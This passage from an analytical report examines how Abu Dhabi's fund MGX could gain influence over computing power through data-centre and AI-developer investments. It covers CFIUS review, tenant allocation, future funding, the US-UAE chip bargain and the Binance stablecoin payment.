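By September 2026 AIP had a second large target, the Asia-Pacific data centres of Stack Infrastructure. Warner reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (2026) that AIP and IFM Investors, an Australian fund manager, were in exclusive talks to buy them, meaning that the seller had agreed not to negotiate with anyone else for a time. Stack belongs to Blue Owl, the investment firm that also appears to part-own the Abilene site.

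The deal could value the business at $20 billion to $25 billion, although Blue Owl had first sought more than $30 billion, according to 金融界's *传贝莱德(BLK.US)与IFM接近敲定250亿美元收购Stack亚太数据中心* (2026). The sites are in Tokyo, Osaka, Melbourne, Sydney and Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city next to Singapore. The bidders were still preparing to examine the business in detail, and people familiar with the matter warned that the talks could fail. The parties do not appear to have announced a deal since.

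If they agree, Aligned, its $5 billion of expansion money and Stack's Asian business would total as much as $70 billion. Part of that would not come from AIP's $100 billion, because MGX, GIP and IFM would be paying it outside the partnership. The money would also largely go to buying businesses from earlier owners, whereas the founders had said in 2024 that they would invest in "new and expanded data centers". Buying Stack would add computing capacity in the region only if the new owners then paid to expand its data centres.

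## What influence the investments give Abu Dhabi over computing power

Abu Dhabi could use MGX's investments to gain influence over computing power in four ways. It could use votes and board seats, choose who gets capacity in the data centres it part-owns, withhold money that companies will need later, or bargain with the US government.

### Votes and board seats

An investor with enough votes in Aligned could press the company to build in one state rather than another, or to expand faster. Smaller investors sometimes negotiate a veto over particular decisions, such as the annual budget.

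MGX may be Aligned's largest owner, but the buyers have not published how they divided the votes or who sits on the board. MGX is one of many minority investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and there is no public sign that it has a board seat at any of them.

A foreign investor that wants such rights in a US company may also face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can clear a deal, attach conditions, or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell. Its rules define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses that power. The rules set no ownership threshold, so a minority stake can count as control if it comes with vetoes over the budget or the choice of executives.

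CFIUS can also review some stakes that fall short of control. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes these as investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data that give the investor a say in decisions or special access. A full filing usually adds three and a half to five months to a deal. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) explains that state funds investing in data centres as limited partners may therefore choose to be passive, giving up governance rights and inside information, which can take the investment outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. They also lose most of the influence that the stake might have brought. MGX's position in Aligned is hard to call passive, since MGX helped found AIP and also bought shares in its own name.

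Most filings are voluntary. A state-linked buyer generally has to file if it acquires at least 25% of the votes in a US business in one of those three sensitive categories and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the buyer. If the buyer is a partnership, the 49% threshold applies to ownership of its manager. MGX's share of the votes in Aligned and Abu Dhabi's exact share of MGX are not public, and it is unclear whether Aligned is in a sensitive category. Morgan Lewis notes that data centres are more likely to concern CFIUS if they host sensitive personal data or serve government or defence customers.

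No CFIUS review of the Aligned purchase is public. By law, CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including whether anyone has filed, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show there was no review. The late closing isn't evidence of a dispute either, because lapses in government funding froze CFIUS's deadlines for more than 120 days in total, and large deals often close late for ordinary reasons.

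Investors from the UAE filed 18 full notices with CFIUS in 2025, more than investors from any country except China and Japan, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). CFIUS cleared 15 notices from all countries that year on condition that the parties took steps to reduce national security risk. Its annual report listed proxy agreements among its tools for the first time. Under such an agreement, a person acceptable to CFIUS exercises the foreign owner's voting rights. MGX could own a large part of Aligned on those terms and have almost no say in running it, but CFIUS does not publish individual agreements.

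The Trump administration is also planning a faster route for trusted investors, the Known Investor Program. Investors would give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they had a deal to file. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the underlying policy expressly covers sovereign wealth funds from allied and partner countries. The Treasury started a pilot in 2025 and took public comments until March 2026. Applicants would need a clean record with CFIUS and limited ties to adversary countries, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. In September 2026 a Treasury official said the US expected to introduce the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Dechert warns investors not to assume that joining will guarantee clearance or shorten the legal deadlines.

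### Deciding who gets capacity

When data centres are scarce, an owner can choose which customer gets the next building. MGX could try to favour G42 or the AI developers it has shares in. It could do little about buildings that Aligned has already let, because a tenant with a long lease keeps the space as long as it meets the terms. Amazon, for example, can stay in the buildings it rents from Blackstone for up to 32 years, and Meta, not its landlord, decides whether to extend the El Paso lease.

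Aligned's owners can therefore choose tenants only for new buildings and for space whose leases have expired. Aligned plans to build a lot, so they will have many tenants to choose. They have a strong financial reason to pick the hyperscalers that already provide most of its business, since lenders prefer tenants that are sure to pay. If MGX got Aligned to turn away Microsoft in favour of a riskier customer, MGX's co-owners would lose money and Microsoft, a founding member of AIP, would presumably object. There is no public evidence that MGX has told Aligned or Vantage to accept or refuse a tenant.

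Through Campus AI, a venture in France, MGX plans to build up to 3 GW of data-centre capacity with the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI developer Mistral, which will get priority access, as Varghese reports. The terms of that access are not public, but priority access normally lets one customer claim capacity before others. If the campus were full, Mistral's rivals, including all three American developers that MGX has backed, would have to wait or go elsewhere.

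Campus AI shows that MGX is willing to join a venture that reserves computing power for a chosen company. It is weaker evidence of Emirati influence, because the chosen company is French and a partner in the venture, and a French state bank is also a partner. France may have wanted the priority clause more than Abu Dhabi did. The 3 GW of capacity is also only planned, and MGX's share of the venture is not public.

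The project may matter more as an alternative to American AI. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an American law and policy journal, interprets MGX's backing for the Mistral site as a sign that Abu Dhabi wants options outside the American and Chinese AI industries. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has denied this, saying "We are not hedging," according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The French investment is small compared with MGX's American ones, but it would give Abu Dhabi an alternative if relations with Washington soured.

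### Withholding future money

AI developers and data-centre builders raise money repeatedly. A company that hopes an investor will join its next round has a reason to keep that investor happy, even if the investor never makes a threat. However, MGX can't take back money it has already paid for new shares, and refusing to invest again could lower the value of the shares it holds. The company raising money can also look for another investor, which is easiest when its business is doing well.

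In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He said this would probably enrich dictators, but that staying at the front of AI development would be much harder without Gulf capital. Amodei argued that Anthropic could accept a purely financial stake and still oppose large AI training centres in the Gulf, which he said would give authoritarian governments power over the technology itself. He conceded that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf investors some soft power, and proposed refusing any request for more than a financial return.

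MGX then bought Anthropic shares three times in 2026. This makes it the kind of repeat investor Amodei worried about in the memo, but there is no public evidence that MGX asked for anything except shares. Anthropic also seems to have stayed out of the Gulf build-out so far. In July 2026 the US government named eight American companies that could receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, and Anthropic was not among them. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic kept to Amodei's distinction, since it rents much of its computing power and may not have needed its own licence. Withholding money would probably give MGX less influence over Anthropic than in 2025, because Anthropic can now sell shares to the public.

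Aligned may be more exposed to pressure from MGX, because much of its capacity is still planned and its owners' next $5 billion will not pay for all of it. If MGX declined to contribute further, the other owners would have to find the money or build more slowly. Applying pressure this way would be expensive for MGX, because it would delay data centres that MGX part-owns.

The 2026 war with Iran gave Gulf governments another possible reason to cut investment abroad, since they might need the money at home. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, more than four months after they went down. MGX nevertheless closed its $49 billion fund that month, completed the Aligned purchase and committed more money to it, and bought Anthropic shares in November. Investors had probably promised some of that money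 before the war, and MGX had signed the Aligned deal in 2025, so the November purchase is the best evidence that MGX kept making new investments abroad.

An article in Just Security suggests that the war may have made foreign data centres more attractive to Gulf investors. Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States. The article models a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. With those changes, returns in the UAE probably fell below those in the United States. UAE officials reported in June 2026 that the country was well ahead of its first-year target for investing in America, but they published no breakdown. This evidence does not measure Gulf investment abroad as a whole, but it does suggest that the war did not cause MGX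 to retreat.

### The bargain over chips

Abu Dhabi wants to build huge data centres at home, and it needs American chips to fill them. Since 2023 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to the UAE for fear that they could reach China. Investment in America is one thing Abu Dhabi can offer in return for the chips.

The two governments made the bargain explicit in May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1 GW data centre, and includes a promise to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the United States. In return, the UAE agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion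 in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This commitment supported a broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

Neither summary includes a number of chips. People familiar with the talks gave the usual figure of up to 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42, and said the UAE must match the chips it receives dollar for dollar (Bloomberg, in The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025)). This reported rule could give quite different results from the public wording, because it compares sums of money rather than the size and power of data centres.

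Stargate UAE, the first large project on the Abu Dhabi campus, shares a name with the American Stargate but has different backers. G42 is paying for the 1 GW site's buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The partners planned to finish the first 200 MW by the end of 2026. MGX was not among the partners named at the launch, although Ahmed Yahia has counted the Abu Dhabi campus among MGX's infrastructure platforms.

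The chips arrived more slowly than Abu Dhabi wanted. In October 2025 the US Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, but none for G42. An American official told Bloomberg that the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a matching investment in the United States. In November the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year reportedly planned for G42. At the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 35,000 would use about 70 MW. The UAE confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, but did not say how many chips it contained.

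In July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The two companies' permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the department renews it. The department also promises in the rule to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE. MGX transactions still need a licence, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes, and the exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies.

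When the department announced the rule, it said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). MGX's investments probably count towards that promise in general, but the governments have not published a list of qualifying projects, and no public document confirms that Aligned or any other deal counts. The closest evidence is a June statement, UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), about a meeting between the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak to review progress on the two countries' economic agreements. It describes the UAE's AI investments in America as "largely spearheaded by MGX and G42".

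Buying Aligned would satisfy the words "invest in", and Aligned's 6.4 GW of running and planned capacity exceeds the 5 GW planned for Abu Dhabi. If the governments counted all of that capacity, buying the company from an Australian asset manager could in theory fulfil the UAE's promise without adding any buildings in America. If they counted only MGX's share, or only new construction, the UAE would have much more to build.

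Al Mubarak's part in the talks is strong evidence that Abu Dhabi can use MGX's investments in this way. He is MGX's vice-chairman, and Abu Dhabi also appointed him to set up the economic agreement with Lutnick. Sheikh Tahnoon, MGX's chairman, spoke for the UAE when the two countries announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The same people can therefore offer investments in American data centres and ask for chips. They don't need a vote in Aligned to do that, and CFIUS's limits on an investor's control within a company do little to restrain it.

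The United States and the UAE each have bargaining power over the other. In 2025 American officials used the slow release of licences to press the UAE for investment, and they can still let G42's permission expire. But the more AI infrastructure in America depends on Emirati money, the more a future administration would have to lose by offending Abu Dhabi.

### The Binance payment

MGX's purchase of a stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance complicates this bargain. MGX paid the $2 billion price in USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer typically takes in a dollar for each token, invests the money safely and keeps the interest. At a rate of 4%, reserves of $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

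Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July 2026 export rule corrupt. She said the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. Just Security says Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, bought the stake before the November 2025 chip approvals.

*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story, notes that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced it. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support during the war with Iran. Those are real reasons, and the administration had favoured larger chip sales to the Gulf for more than a year. However, a published rule would be unlikely to mention a private motive. The payment created a conflict of interest whether or not it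 changed the decision, because a company tied to the president's family profited from an investor that wanted something from the government.

### Arguments over Gulf money

Supporters of the investments argue that America needs more capital for AI than its own investors can easily provide, and that data centres in Texas or Virginia stay under American law whoever owns them. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco on the Middle East, has said he doesn't see how America can win the AI race without partners that have capital and energy and will reinvest in the United States. The legal point is a good one, because MGX can't move a data centre to Abu Dhabi, and American authorities can inspect it, regulate it or force a sale.

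That argument applies to the data centres MGX buys in America, but much less to the chips that America sends to the UAE in return. American companies will operate many of the UAE sites, but the buildings, the power supply and some of the chips will be under an autocratic government's jurisdiction. Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule gave away control over computing power, which may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, without any visible new security commitments from the UAE. It also argues that the rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy.

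Other researchers are more hopeful. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that approved sales would keep the Gulf tied to American technology as its data centres grew. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, acknowledges that the Gulf partners are not democracies but suggests that the partnerships could still become models for others if they include transparency, accountability and security. New Lines Institute (2026), another Washington think tank, counts Abu Dhabi's pursuit of American semiconductors, AI infrastructure and data centres among the major shifts in its relationship with the United States. If that is right, it would be a mistake to judge MGX's purchases as ordinary financial investments.

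China is the hardest part of the dispute. When G42 formed its partnership with Microsoft, it promised to end its ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that selling American chips would keep China out of the Middle East. Some of his colleagues were less worried about Chinese competition, because Huawei was offering Gulf customers only a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. If they were right, America could have asked for stricter terms without losing the sale.

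G42 is also testing a system that would let American officials see who is using the chips in its data centres. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, has praised it as a voluntary step towards transparency. Just Security objects that the earlier export licences limited remote access from China, and that those limits disappear when no licence is needed. General American bans on certain users and uses still apply, but officials have less power to set conditions in advance.

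Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. The July rule refers to the same plan, and G42 must apply for a new authorisation if it has not become a US company by April 2027. But the rule does not define "US company", so it is unclear whether Sheikh Tahnoon could keep control of G42 after the change.
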